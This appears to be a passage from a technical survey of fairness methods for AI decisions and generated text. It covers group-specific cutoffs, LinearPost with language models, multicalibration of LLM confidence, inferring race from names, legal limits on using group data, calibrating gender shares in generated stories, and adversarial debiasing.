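Randomizing also leads the employer to interview 100 more unqualified people from the first group and no more qualified ones. If both kinds of mistake count equally, lowering the first group to the second group's original rates, 0.50 and 0.10, would produce fewer mistakes, 520 in total. This satisfies equalized odds by rejecting 150 more qualified people from the first group, and it helps nobody in the second. Hardt and colleagues' method finds the solution with the lowest expected loss for whatever weights the user gives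 the two kinds of mistake, so those weights determine whether equality comes from raising one group's rates or lowering the other's.

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in the decision maker bearing the loss from the adjustment, because this gives the decision maker a reason to collect data that predict better for the second group. But the adjustment also harms the qualified applicants whom the employer now rejects, and they cannot improve the model.

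Lowering the cutoff for one group has the same effect as raising that group's scores and keeping a common cutoff. Lowering the second group's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.2 is equivalent to adding 1.39 to each of its logits. An applicant with a 20% chance of being qualified would then score 0.5, so the scores would no longer match outcomes. Group-specific cutoffs and group-specific recalibration maps therefore have similar code but different aims, and a recalibration map fitted to outcomes would undo the shift.

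### A small model that corrects a large one

Text rarely comes with group labels, so Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, chose a correction that needs them only in training. The Google team asked the language model PaLM 2 S whether online comments were toxic and turned the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" into a score. They grouped comments by the people mentioned, not by who wrote them. Being flagged is the bad outcome here, so equal opportunity meant equal false positive rates, with harmless comments equally likely to be flagged whichever group they mention.

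They did not. The false positive rate was 1.89 times as high for comments that mentioned Muslims as for comments that mentioned Christians, and 1.48 times as high for comments that mentioned Jews. For comments about Buddhists it was lower, at 0.75 times the Christian rate. The researchers also trained a logistic regression on the model's internal activations. It classified comments better overall, but the ratios for Muslims and Jews rose to 2.24 and 1.71. (Both classifiers had a demanding standard to meet, since a comment counted as toxic if even one human rater had called it so.)

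The correction adds a second, small model. It reads the same comment and outputs a number that is added to the large model's logit:

corrected logit(x) = original logit(x) + correction(x)

Training chooses the small model that minimizes

KL(corrected scores, original scores) + λ × D

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the corrected probabilities have moved from the original ones. Small changes add little to it. For a comment with a score of 0.70, lowering the logit by 0.2 adds 0.004, while lowering it by 1.0, which reduces the score to 0.46, adds 0.12. The second term, D, is a distance between the score distributions of harmless comments that mention the group and harmless comments that mention the majority group. A larger λ puts more weight on fairness and less on staying close to the original model.

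The correction depends on the text, so it can lower the scores of harmless comments about Islam without changing the scores of others, and it can change the ranking of comments. It receives no group label when it makes a decision, but it can infer the group from the words. It is not confidence calibration, because the first term pulls the scores towards the model's earlier scores and neither term rewards a match with observed frequencies.

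On PaLM 2 S, the correction narrowed the gap in false positive rates without a severe loss of performance. Prompting did much worse. The researchers asked the model to be as fair as possible, then added a mention of religious groups in general, and finally named the particular group. The false positive rates for comments about Muslims and Jews still stayed about 40% above the rate for comments about Christians. Each prompt either left the disparity high or reduced it but lowered performance.

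Atwood and colleagues explain this result plausibly. Equal error rates depend on a whole collection of decisions, while the model processes one comment at a time, without information about how it treated the others. A prompt also has no equivalent of λ for an engineer to increase. Still, they tested only a few handwritten prompts on one model family and one data set, and more capable models might follow such instructions better.

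The researchers could also add the fairness penalty while training the classifier, a logistic regression on internal activations. This generally gave a better combination of fairness and performance than correcting the finished classifier. The comparison covers only this classifier, because the prompted model had no training stage in which to add a penalty. It therefore does not show that retraining a language model would work better than correcting its outputs, a wider dispute that a later section discusses.

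In the last experiment, the small model took as input a simple, separately trained representation of each comment instead of PaLM 2's activations. The team trained the small model to correct PaLM 2 S, then applied it unchanged to the larger PaLM 2 L. It still reduced the disparity, although performance fell further than it had with PaLM 2 S. An employer who switches models might therefore keep some of the benefit, but would have to measure the error rates again.

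### Closed models and the LinearPost rule

Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, developed a method for closed models such as GPT-4o, whose users see some log-probabilities but no weights or activations. It asks the model for two things, the label and the person's group. The reason for the second question lies in a rule called LinearPost, which Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, had derived earlier. For an input x, the rule chooses the answer y with the smallest value of

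r(x, y) + sum over groups k of g(x, k) × w(y, k)

Here r(x, y) is the estimated probability that y is wrong, g(x, k) is the estimated probability that the person belongs to group k, and w(y, k) is a penalty or discount for giving answer y to members of that group.

Suppose an employer wants demographic parity between women and men, and the method sets a discount of 0.1 on "interview" for women and a penalty of 0.1 for men. Let p be an applicant's score and q the estimated probability that the applicant is a woman. "Interview" wins if

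(1 − p) − 0.1q + 0.1(1 − q) < p, which means p > 0.55 − 0.1q

The cutoff falls from 0.55 for an applicant who is certainly a man to 0.45 for one who is certainly a woman, and it is 0.50 if the application gives no hint of gender. When gender is recorded, q is always 0 or 1, so the rule has only two cutoffs. For equalized odds, the groups in the formula combine gender with qualification, such as "qualified women". Employers don't know who is qualified when they make the decision, so they have to estimate membership in these groups even if everyone's gender is on file.

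A linear program finds the weights w that satisfy the fairness criterion with the fewest errors. Xian and Zhao proved that if r and g are the best possible estimates, the resulting rule is the most accurate one that meets the criterion, apart from ties that a small random disturbance can break. With imperfect estimates, the rule may be less accurate, but it stays fair as long as the group estimates are multicalibrated.

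The group estimates have to be calibrated among people with similar scores, not just over the whole pool, so that the program can count how many women a cutoff excludes. If a pool is half women, a predictor that gives everyone a 50% chance of being a woman is perfectly calibrated overall. But the program would calculate the same interview rate for women and men under any rule, so it would find no gap to correct.

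For language models, Xian and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. Ask the model for the label, for example whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and record the log-probability of each option.
2. For each possible label, ask for the group, for example "Given the income is >$50k, what is the race?"
3. Add the log-probabilities from the two steps to get one number for every combination of label and group.
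4. Fit a logistic regression that converts these numbers into calibrated probabilities, using examples with known labels and groups.
5. Apply LinearPost, or another fairness algorithm, to the calibrated probabilities.

The fourth step is a recalibration map, a version of Platt scaling that handles several answers at once. The method is group-blind in that nobody supplies a person's group at decision time, but it depends on guessing that group. If the text makes the group obvious, one question about the label and one about the group are enough. For the many interfaces that do not now provide log-probabilities, Xian and colleagues suggest repeated sampling or stated confidence, but their own experiments used log-probabilities.

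They tested the procedure on five data sets, three of them tabular data rewritten as text.

| Data set | Prediction | Groups | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 2,000 |
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Race, five categories | 10,000 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Black or white | 2,000 |
| BiasBios | Occupation, from a biography | Sex | 20,000 |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of a comment | Religions mentioned | 20,000 |

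The researchers tested GPT-4o and three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Besides LinearPost, they tried two algorithms that build fairness into the training of the small final classifier. The fairness algorithms generally gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than mixing an unconstrained classifier with one that always gives the most common answer. The procedure worked with both GPT-4o and the open models, and more capable models tended to do better.

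On the open models, Xian and colleagues could compare two inputs to the same fairness algorithms, the models' answers to their questions and the models' internal activations. The answers worked better, although they contain far less information. On the Adult dataset, they amount to four numbers per person, while Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 activations, more than twice the number of training examples. A classifier with more inputs than training examples easily fits chance patterns in the training data.

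More training data reverses this advantage. A separate experiment on Adult with the two Llama models varied the training set from 100 to 20,000 examples. The four numbers gave the best results below about 1,000 examples. Above that, their results stopped improving, and first the original table columns and then the activations overtook them. The experiment did not include GPT-4o, a closed model whose activations are not available. An employer with 500 past decisions would have good reason to ask a language model, but one with 20,000 rows of structured data might do better by training an ordinary classifier on them.

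To check whether the question about the group was necessary, Xian and colleagues repeated the experiments with the label question alone. The results got worse in most settings, with exceptions on three data sets, and the analysis explains two of these. On COMPAS, the group question added little because the model could hardly tell a defendant's race from the record. A logistic regression fitted to all the model's answers recovered race with a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares classified correctly in each group) of 0.656, where guessing would achieve 0.5. On BiasBios, the question added little because the model's probabilities for the 28 occupations already revealed a person's sex with a balanced accuracy of 0.877. Asking directly raised this to 0.996.

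The COMPAS result shows a limit of any group-blind method. If the input contains little information about a person's race, the rule cannot apply its adjustments to the right people, and recorded group membership would help more than a better prompt.

### Multicalibrating a language model's confidence

Multicalibration repeatedly corrects scores in overlapping groups. LinearPost requires group estimates that are multicalibrated, but multicalibration can also be used on its own as the correction. Researchers have applied it to language models in at least four experiments, all of which were about confidence calibration and only one of which used demographic groups.

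In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) had Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct write biographies of 8,541 public figures. They split each biography into separate claims and scored each claim for its probability of being true. They then used attributes from Wikidata, an online database, to form 77 overlapping groups. These attributes, which include sex, describe the subjects of the biographies, not the users who read them.

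One of their methods extends Platt scaling with an extra term for each group:

new logit = a × old score + b + sum of c(g) over the groups g that the person belongs to

Fitting these terms makes the average score in each group equal that group's base rate on the data used for the fit, which is a weaker condition than multicalibration. Liu and Wu compared the method with ordinary Platt scaling. Each claim's starting score was the share of repeated biographies that contained it.

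For Llama 2, ordinary Platt scaling almost eliminated the overall calibration error. The average squared gap between score and observed frequency fell from 0.323 to 0.0002, or a typical gap of about 1.5 percentage points. But in the worst of the 77 groups, the squared gap was still 0.058, or about 24 points. The group terms reduced it to 0.006, or about 8 points, and lowered the Brier score in the worst group from 0.285 to 0.235. Noise may account for some of the remaining error, but it affects both methods and is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

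The benefits have been less consistent when the groups are not demographic. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) scored four open models' answers to exam and trivia questions. They formed groups by clustering similar questions, or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions such as whether a question was about mathematics. On MMLU, a single map much like Platt scaling reduced the average Brier score from 0.305 to 0.228. The standard multicalibration algorithm reached only 0.252, because it kept correcting small groups using too few examples. Detommaso and colleagues then corrected larger ranges of scores at once and stopped when a separate set of examples showed no further improvement. This version reached 0.225, only slightly better than the single map. Group-specific corrections are therefore worth the complexity only if errors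 differ between groups.

Adjusting for groups does not always require group labels. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) studies language models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. These judges tend to favour answers because of their position, their length or the model family that wrote them. The study defined its groups by these properties. The researchers gave a multicalibration algorithm the judge's stated confidence and a numerical representation of the difference between the two answers, but no group labels. Across five data sets, the median reduction in the worst group's error was about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Adding group labels reduced the average errors further, and the average error for length fell by about another third.

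According to the paper's theory, unlabelled correction limits the bias in a group if the representation captures the pattern of the judge's errors, even if it doesn't identify the group. An employer without gender records could hope for the same effect if something in the applications reveals where the scores are wrong. The researchers caution that lower error within groups does not guarantee fairness.

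Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, used non-demographic groups based on question topics and on features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty. Here too, opposite errors cancelled out. Qwen3-8B's answers to computer-security questions with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 had an average score of 0.76, and 75% of them were right. But only 50% were right when the reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, compared with 91% of the rest. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions.

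### When nobody recorded the groups

Methods that target a named demographic group need group labels for at least some training examples, and many organizations have never collected these labels. A common substitute is to infer race from names. The standard technique, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates a person's race from the racial make-up of their neighbourhood and of people who share their surname. Some researchers now ask language models to infer race instead.

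Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, compared how well three language models and older tools labelled the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters, using the self-reported race in the electoral register. Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed the most accurate, with 89.3% of its labels correct, but it labelled only about half of the voters. It gave no usable answer for 75% of Black voters and 18% of Hispanic voters. Pyethnicity, an older tool, got 94.1% right when limited to the same number of its most confident cases. An employer who used Haiku's labels to set group-specific cutoffs would estimate the error rates for Black applicants from only the quarter whose names the model classified.

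Missing labels can also distort comparisons. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average. Haiku's labels overstated this difference by 6.0 years, mostly because Haiku returned "Unknown" more often for older Black voters. Reweighting the labelled voters by race could not correct this error because it arose within a racial group.

Wrong group labels usually make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose an employer has equal numbers of white and Black applicants and interviews 60% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black applicants. The employer uses names to split the pool into two halves, one 80% Black and the other 80% white. The interview rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44% in the first half and 56% in the second. If the employer labels everyone in the first half Black and everyone in the second white, the gap appears to be 12 points instead of 20.

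Using probabilities instead of labels makes the estimate of the gap worse, even though the probabilities in this example are perfectly calibrated. Each applicant now counts partly towards both groups. The estimated rate is 0.8 × 44% + 0.2 × 56% = 46.4% for Black applicants and 53.6% for white applicants, so the estimated gap shrinks from 12 points to 7.2.

Pipal and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. In their sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 53 percentage points. Depending on the tool, estimates based on labels understated this gap by 36% to 65%, and estimates weighted by probabilities understated it by 58% to 81%. Although Pyethnicity's probabilities gave the share of Black voters to within 0.3 percentage points, they understated the gap in party registration by 61%, compared with 49% for its labels.

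This happens because the probabilities are right for each name but wrong once the outcome is known. In the hiring example, 80% of the first half are Black, but only 73% of those who get an interview are. Xian and Zhao's guarantee avoids this problem by requiring group estimates to stay accurate among people with the same score, which BISG does not ensure.

A statistical method called BIRDiE addresses this problem by estimating race and outcome together, so that a voter's party registration helps refine the estimate of race. Its main version came within 3 points of the true gap. BIRDiE assumes that names are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area, which may not hold in hiring if recruiters react to the name itself. Pipal and colleagues also combined the language models' answers with BISG. This raised the accuracy of individual predictions by 3.9 to 5.4 percentage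 points, but they could not show that it improved BIRDiE's estimates of the gaps.

Asking a sample of people which group they belong to may be better than inferring it for everyone. Xian and colleagues' procedure needs true group labels only for its training examples, and it compared best with the alternatives when there were fewer than 1,000 of these examples. A few hundred applicants who report their own race could be enough to fit a correction, if they resemble the applicants who don't report it.

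### Legal limits on using group data

Even an organization with good group data may not be free to use them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets companies that develop high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must follow safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards. The European Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments extended this permission to other AI systems and to organizations that use them. In the United States, the main objection is to the cutoffs themselves. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, so the separate cutoffs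 in the hiring example would probably be illegal. Unequal selection rates can also cause legal trouble. Under the "80% rule", which Hardt and colleagues mention, a rate for one group below four fifths of another's is a sign of possible discrimination. LinearPost uses estimated groups, but the ban on separate cutoffs may still apply to it, because an applicant's estimated race or sex still changes the cutoff they have to meet.

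## Experiments that change how often generated text portrays each group

The experiments in this section mostly concern output-frequency calibration, with targets such as the share of doctors who are women, because this kind of bias is visible only across many outputs. A story about a male doctor isn't wrong by itself, but a pattern appears if a model writes a thousand stories and every doctor is a man. Some experiments change the model's weights and others leave them frozen.

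The direction of the skew depends on the prompt and on what is measured. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write story openings about people in 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. Gemma 2 9B had the second-strongest skew towards women. Yet when Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B for very simple children's stories, only 18% of its lawyers were women. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) instead counted gendered cues across whole stories and found that 61% were male on average. A correction fitted to one kind of text could therefore worsen the skew in another.

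### The smallest correction that reaches a target

Suppose a model continues a sentence about a doctor with "she" 20% of the time and "he" 80% of the time, and the target is 50%. With whole stories, there are many ways to reach a target, including bad ones such as repeating one story about a female doctor. Researchers therefore look for the distribution q that meets the target while staying as close as possible to the original distribution p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

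KL(q, p) = sum over texts x of q(x) × log[q(x)/p(x)]

Let f(x) be 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, s the feature's original rate and t its target rate. The divergence then splits into

t log(t/s) + (1 − t) log[(1 − t)/(1 − s)] + t × (KL among texts with the feature) + (1 − t) × (KL among texts without it)

The target fixes the first two terms. The last two are never negative, and they are zero when texts of the same kind keep their relative probabilities. The smallest correction therefore multiplies the probability of every text with the feature by the same factor, e^λ, and rescales:

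p*(x) = p(x) × exp(λ f(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This multiplies the odds of the feature by e^λ, so

e^λ = [t/(1 − t)] / [s/(1 − s)]

For the doctor, e^λ is 1/0.25 = 4, so λ is ln 4, or about 1.39. Multiplying the probability of "she" by 4 gives 0.8, the same as "he", and rescaling makes each 0.5. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8), or about 0.22 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Raising a feature from 7.4% to 50% gives a divergence of about 0.65 nats. With several features, the exponent becomes a sum with a separate λ for each feature.

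Between two words, this is the same constant shift of the logit difference as in label-prior correction, except that someone chooses the target.

### Why whole texts are harder

For a single word, software can read both probabilities, multiply one by four and rescale. Applying that correction to every pronoun in a story would produce a doctor who is "he" in one sentence and "she" in the next. The correction has to act on the story as a whole, but a language model supplies probabilities only for the next token. After the text so far, c, the exact corrected probability of a next token w is proportional to

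p(w | c) × average of exp(λ f(x)) over every way the model might finish the text after c and w

There are too many possible endings to list. The average also matters before any pronoun appears, because a first name in the opening sentence can determine a character's gender.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, first sampled texts from the original model, weighted each by exp(λ f(x)), and adjusted λ until the weighted share reached the target. They then trained a copy of the model to imitate the weighted distribution. In each round, a sampling model generated texts, and training gave more weight to those that were more probable under the weighted distribution than under the sampling model. Whenever the copy came closer to the weighted distribution than the sampling model was, it replaced that model.

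One experiment used a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies in the style of Wikipedia, 7.4% of them about women. With a target of 50%, the share rose to about 36%. A second experiment set targets for four fields at once. Science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and art from about 10% to 32%, both short of their 40% targets, while sport fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, close to its target of 10%. The frequency of rare features is harder to raise because few of the sampled texts contain them. When the goal was for all biographies to be about scientists and half of them about women, 75% were about scientists and 29% about women.

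### Calibrating children's stories by profession

Smith and colleagues developed two training methods for the same problem and tested them on Gemma-2-9B-IT. The prompt asked for a story in words a three-year-old would understand, beginning "Once upon a time there was a", followed by a profession. They first added a request for male and female characters with roughly equal probability. This reduced the imbalance but left much of it, so they kept the request and also trained the model.

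They coded each story as 1 for a female character, −1 for a male one and 0 if the gender was unclear, and aimed for an average of zero in each of eight professions. The first method minimizes what they call the relax loss:

(average code − target)² + w × KL(new model, original model)

A smaller weight w brings the model closer to the target but lets it move further from the original. The second method, the reward loss, first estimates λ from the original model's stories, as Khalifa and colleagues did, and then minimizes

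KL(new model, original model) − average of λ × code

This is ordinary reward training, with a reward of λ for a woman and −λ for a man. Rewards alone would push the model towards a single gender. The KL term prevents this, and the exponential correction minimizes the sum.

Chance inflates the relax loss, just as it inflates ECE in small groups. Each training step used 64 stories per profession, and in a sample of that size even a perfectly balanced model has an average squared imbalance of about 1/64. Smith and colleagues subtract an estimate of this noise.

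Both methods fine-tune the model's weights. Smith and colleagues trained an adapter of 110 million added weights for 200 steps, which took six hours on one H100 chip. They then generated 2,048 stories per profession and measured the imbalance as

|men − women| / (men + women)

On this scale, a profession with 18% women scores 0.64. At the same distance from the original model, the reward loss left slightly less imbalance than Khalifa and colleagues' method. The relax loss reduced imbalance more than threefold relative to "the baseline", which appears to mean Khalifa and colleagues' method rather than the original model. The relax loss also moved the model further from the original.

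They measured that distance by adding the KL divergences in both directions. Even the version with the weakest restraint stayed below 1.7 nats per story, or under 0.01 per token. By the same measure, the smallest possible correction that moves a profession from 18% women to 50% has a distance of (0.5 − 0.18) × ln(0.82/0.18), or 0.49 nats. Professions with a stronger initial skew need larger corrections, but some of the excess over the minimum probably comes from changes unrelated to gender.

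Smith and colleagues saw no loss of quality in sample stories, but reading a few samples is a weak test. When they used the relax loss to balance the animals in an image generator's output, about 8% of the new images showed none of the six animals they wanted, and some blended several. The gender labels were also crude, since a program assigned them by looking for a pronoun at the start of the second sentence, then for a title or first name in the first sentence.

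Of six professions left out of the training, four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced. Anyone who calibrates a model on some professions would therefore still have to check the stories it writes about others.

In simulations, the relax loss handled up to 1,000 targets at once, while the reward loss usually failed above 30 because no suitable λ existed for the sampled data. Both methods removed 80–90% of the error for a feature that appeared once in 100 samples, and about half for one that appeared once in 1,000.

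### Methods that leave the weights alone

The simplest alternative is to generate extra texts and discard some. In the doctor example, an employer could keep every story about a woman and a random quarter of the stories about men. The remaining stories follow the exponential correction exactly, provided the gender labels are right. The employer keeps 40% of the stories, so each usable story takes 2.5 attempts on average. If only 7.4% of the original stories were about women, each usable story would take nearly seven. This method needs no logits, but it doesn't suit a chat service that displays words as the model produces them.

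Multi-perspective fusion uses prompts instead. *MPF* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the sentiment of answers about universities, not to gender. The researchers wrote five prompts that made Qwen-turbo answer as an optimist, a realist, an empathetic person, a cautious person or a critic. An optimizer then found the mixture of these perspectives whose sentiment best matched a target distribution. For each new question, the software either draws one perspective at random according to the mixture, or draws several and has a model merge the answers.

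One target treated every university alike. On 40 questions not used to fit the mixture, the KL divergence from this target fell from 2.07 to 0.09 with single draws and 0.07 with merged answers. The average gap on individual questions, which the paper calls calibration error although it isn't expected calibration error (ECE), fell only from 0.26 to 0.18 and 0.20, respectively. The method therefore matched the overall distribution of sentiment much better than the right sentiment for each question. Guan and colleagues didn't measure fluency, and they note that generating several answers takes extra computation.

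The method enforces whatever distribution the user supplies, including a biased one. When the second target was a simulated recruiter who favoured top universities, the method reproduced this bias almost as faithfully as it had matched the first target, with a KL divergence of 0.18 for single draws.

Other methods steer the model while it writes. Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models, one on stereotyped sentences from Reddit and one on the same kind of sentences with the stereotypes reversed. At each token, they combined the logits as

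new logits = z + α × (z_reversed − z_stereotyped)

where z comes from the large model. A word becomes more likely if the reversed-stereotype model favours it more than the stereotyped one does. Training the small models took about five minutes, but the method needs the large model's logits and a shared vocabulary.

The table shows the results for gender with α = 1, from a single run. The regard gap is the difference in how favourably the text portrays men and women, according to a classifier. The Hellinger distance compares next-word probabilities after prompts about men and women. Lower is better for both measures. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a stereotyped completion to a reversed one, and 50 is ideal. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so an increase indicates a loss of fluency.

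| Model | Regard gap | Hellinger distance | Stereotype score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, original | 1.97 | 13.53 | 65.58 | 19.10 |
| GPT-2 Medium, steered | 1.47 | 12.98 | 63.12 | 20.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 1.56 | 19.41 | 67.30 | 10.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, steered | 1.07 | 25.82 | 62.39 | 11.03 |

Perplexity rose by 5% and 6%. For Llama, two measures of bias improved while the Hellinger distance got worse, so whether the steering succeeded depends on the metric. Tong and colleagues also noticed that the steering tended to suppress the word "nurse" instead of spreading it evenly between men and women, because the training sentences contrasted women who are nurses with women who are doctors.

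*Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) reduces bias using only a model's text interface. A second model scores each proposed word for fairness and fluency, and the writing model revises words that fail. On single-word completions, this raised the fairness score, which runs from 0 to 1, by up to 0.40 while preserving fluency. For longer text, a quick check decides which words need the full procedure. The check flagged 13% of words with GPT-4o-mini, which kept computation near twice the normal amount, but it flagged 95% with Gemma 3.

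Neither steering method directly sets how often generated text portrays each group. The strength α has no direct link to a 50% target, and a judge that evaluates one word at a time has no record of how many earlier doctors were male when it evaluates "he".

Intervening more than necessary makes generated text somewhat less fluent. *LIDAO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) aims to make a model's text equally positive about every group. Earlier methods made all text positive or removed every sign of gender. Liu and colleagues proved that a weaker condition is enough: each new word may carry information about the group or the sentiment, but not both. Their method therefore intervenes on only one of the two at each step, changing the model's weights and undoing the change after each word. It gave a better trade-off between fairness and fluency on three models of up to seven billion parameters.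 Because it aims only to make sentiment independent of group, it too does not control how often each group appears.

### Equal shares or real-world statistics

*LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) defines bias as distance from whatever distribution the user wants, and compares equal shares and American labour statistics as targets.

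The case for equal shares is strongest in fiction and advertising, because a story about an engineer isn't a claim about the workforce. Labour statistics also partly reflect past exclusion, and a model that copies them would keep presenting the results of that exclusion to children as natural.

Real-world rates are a better target than an even split when readers treat the text as evidence about the world. Shrestha and Srinivasan give the example of health chatbots, where an even split would mislead because the risk of some diseases differs by sex. They also connect departures from reality with the wider problem of models inventing facts. But using real-world rates still requires choosing a country, year and job category. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, use American labour statistics as a point of comparison but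 say explicitly that models need not match them.

The choice between equal shares and realistic rates should therefore depend on the purpose of the text. An employer who wants sample profiles for a recruitment brochure has good reason to choose equal shares, while one who simulates a pool of applicants to plan interviews needs realistic rates.

Equal shares are also easier to achieve. Shrestha and Srinivasan fine-tuned three small models from the BERT family, which fill in hidden words, and tested them on sentence templates with professions not used in training. The distance from equal shares fell by more than 98%, while the distance from labour statistics fell by 60% to 67% with their main method. This makes sense because a model can learn "always half" as one rule, but to match labour statistics it must estimate a different rate for each unfamiliar profession.

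On this test, two Llama models, with three and eight billion parameters, started with almost exactly equal shares. Fine-tuning brought them closer to labour statistics, reducing the distance from 0.123 to 0.057 and from 0.118 to 0.051, while perplexity rose by 1% to 6%. Yet in Chen and colleagues' stories, Llama 3.2 3B's share of male characters averaged 20 percentage points below labour statistics.

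The scoring may explain part of this conflict. Shrestha and Srinivasan calculated the Llama models' gender shares from sentence loss, which is usually an average per token. If so, the averaging makes large differences in probability look small. Suppose the male version of an eight-token sentence is five times as probable as the female version. The difference in average loss is ln(5)/8, or 0.20, so their formula gives a male share of 55% instead of 83%. Template scores calculated this way are a poor guide to how often a model portrays each gender when it writes freely.

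### Stereotypes that survive a correct rate

A model can reach an overall rate of 50% women by portraying every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man. Applying the same λ to all professions doesn't solve this, because it multiplies all the odds by the same factor and so keeps the professions in the same order.

Post-training seems to have had roughly this effect. Gadhia and colleagues tested the open model OLMo 3 7B before post-training and after each of three stages, using prompts that asked for text about people in 15 occupations but didn't state their gender. The odds of a female character rose to 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those of the base model, but occupational stereotypes persisted. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise the share of women from 10% to 26% in one occupation and from 90% to 97% in another. Chen and colleagues likewise found that, in all ten of their models,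 the ranking of occupations by gender matched people's stereotypes more closely than labour statistics.

Setting a separate target for each profession, as Smith and colleagues did, addresses the ranking but not what the characters do. Suppose the doctor solves the problem in 60% of a model's stories about male doctors and 30% of those about female doctors. The smallest correction that equalizes the numbers of stories about male and female doctors leaves these percentages unchanged, because it preserves the relative probabilities of stories within each gender.

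Generated text often differs by gender in the traits it emphasises. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-3 described feminine characters mainly by their appearance and associated masculine ones with power. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda et al., 2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models, with prompts that differed only in whether the listener was a daughter or a son. Stories for sons had 8.5% more words about agency, such as taking charge, and 6.7% fewer about warmth and community. Both kinds of words appeared in over 98% of stories for either child, so the difference is in emphasis, and generating equal numbers of stories for girls and boys would not remove it.

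Gadhia and colleagues also found that when the prompt stated a character's gender, post-training increased the variety of content more in stories about men than in stories about women. The increase for men was 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the stage. For women it was 0.27 after the first stage and not significant after the later two. Randomly adding "woman" or "man" to the prompt would therefore produce equal numbers of stories about women and men, but the stories about women would still be less varied.

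The exponential correction can include content if someone defines it as a feature. A developer could set one target for the share of female doctors and others for how often female and male doctors solve the problem, each with its own λ. It is hard to know which features to include and how to measure them. Muthukumarana and colleagues had three people compare 50 pairs of stories, and the people's judgements matched the word counts better on some dimensions than on others. Features left off the list can remain skewed. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), the models' stories showed a gender difference of about 2%, but differences by ethnicity, and by ethnicity and gender combined, exceeded 10%.

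## Adversarial debiasing and post-hoc calibration, compared and combined

Adversarial debiasing changes a model's weights during training so that its scores or internal features reveal less about a person's group. A developer can then fit a recalibration map to the trained model, but some maps undo the debiasing. In this section, calibration means confidence calibration. The experiments use tabular data, clinical records, images and small language models, not the large models behind current chatbots.

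### Training against an adversary

The standard version of adversarial debiasing comes from *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018). A predictor gives each applicant a score, and a second model, the adversary, predicts the applicant's group from that score. The developer trains both models together, adjusting the adversary's weights to improve its predictions and the predictor's weights to improve its own predictions while making the adversary's worse. After training, the developer discards the adversary.

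Let g be the gradient of the predictor's loss, which is the direction in which changing the predictor's weights increases its error fastest. Let h be the same for the adversary's loss, again with respect to the predictor's weights. Each step moves the predictor's weights in the opposite direction to

g − proj(g, h) − αh

Here proj(g, h) is the part of g that lies along h, and α sets how strongly the update counters the adversary. Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (1, 2), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. Without the projection term, the expression is (0.5, 2), so the first weight goes down, which makes the adversary more accurate. With the projection term, it is (−0.5, 2), so the first weight goes up, which makes the adversary less accurate. The predictor still improves because the second weight goes down.

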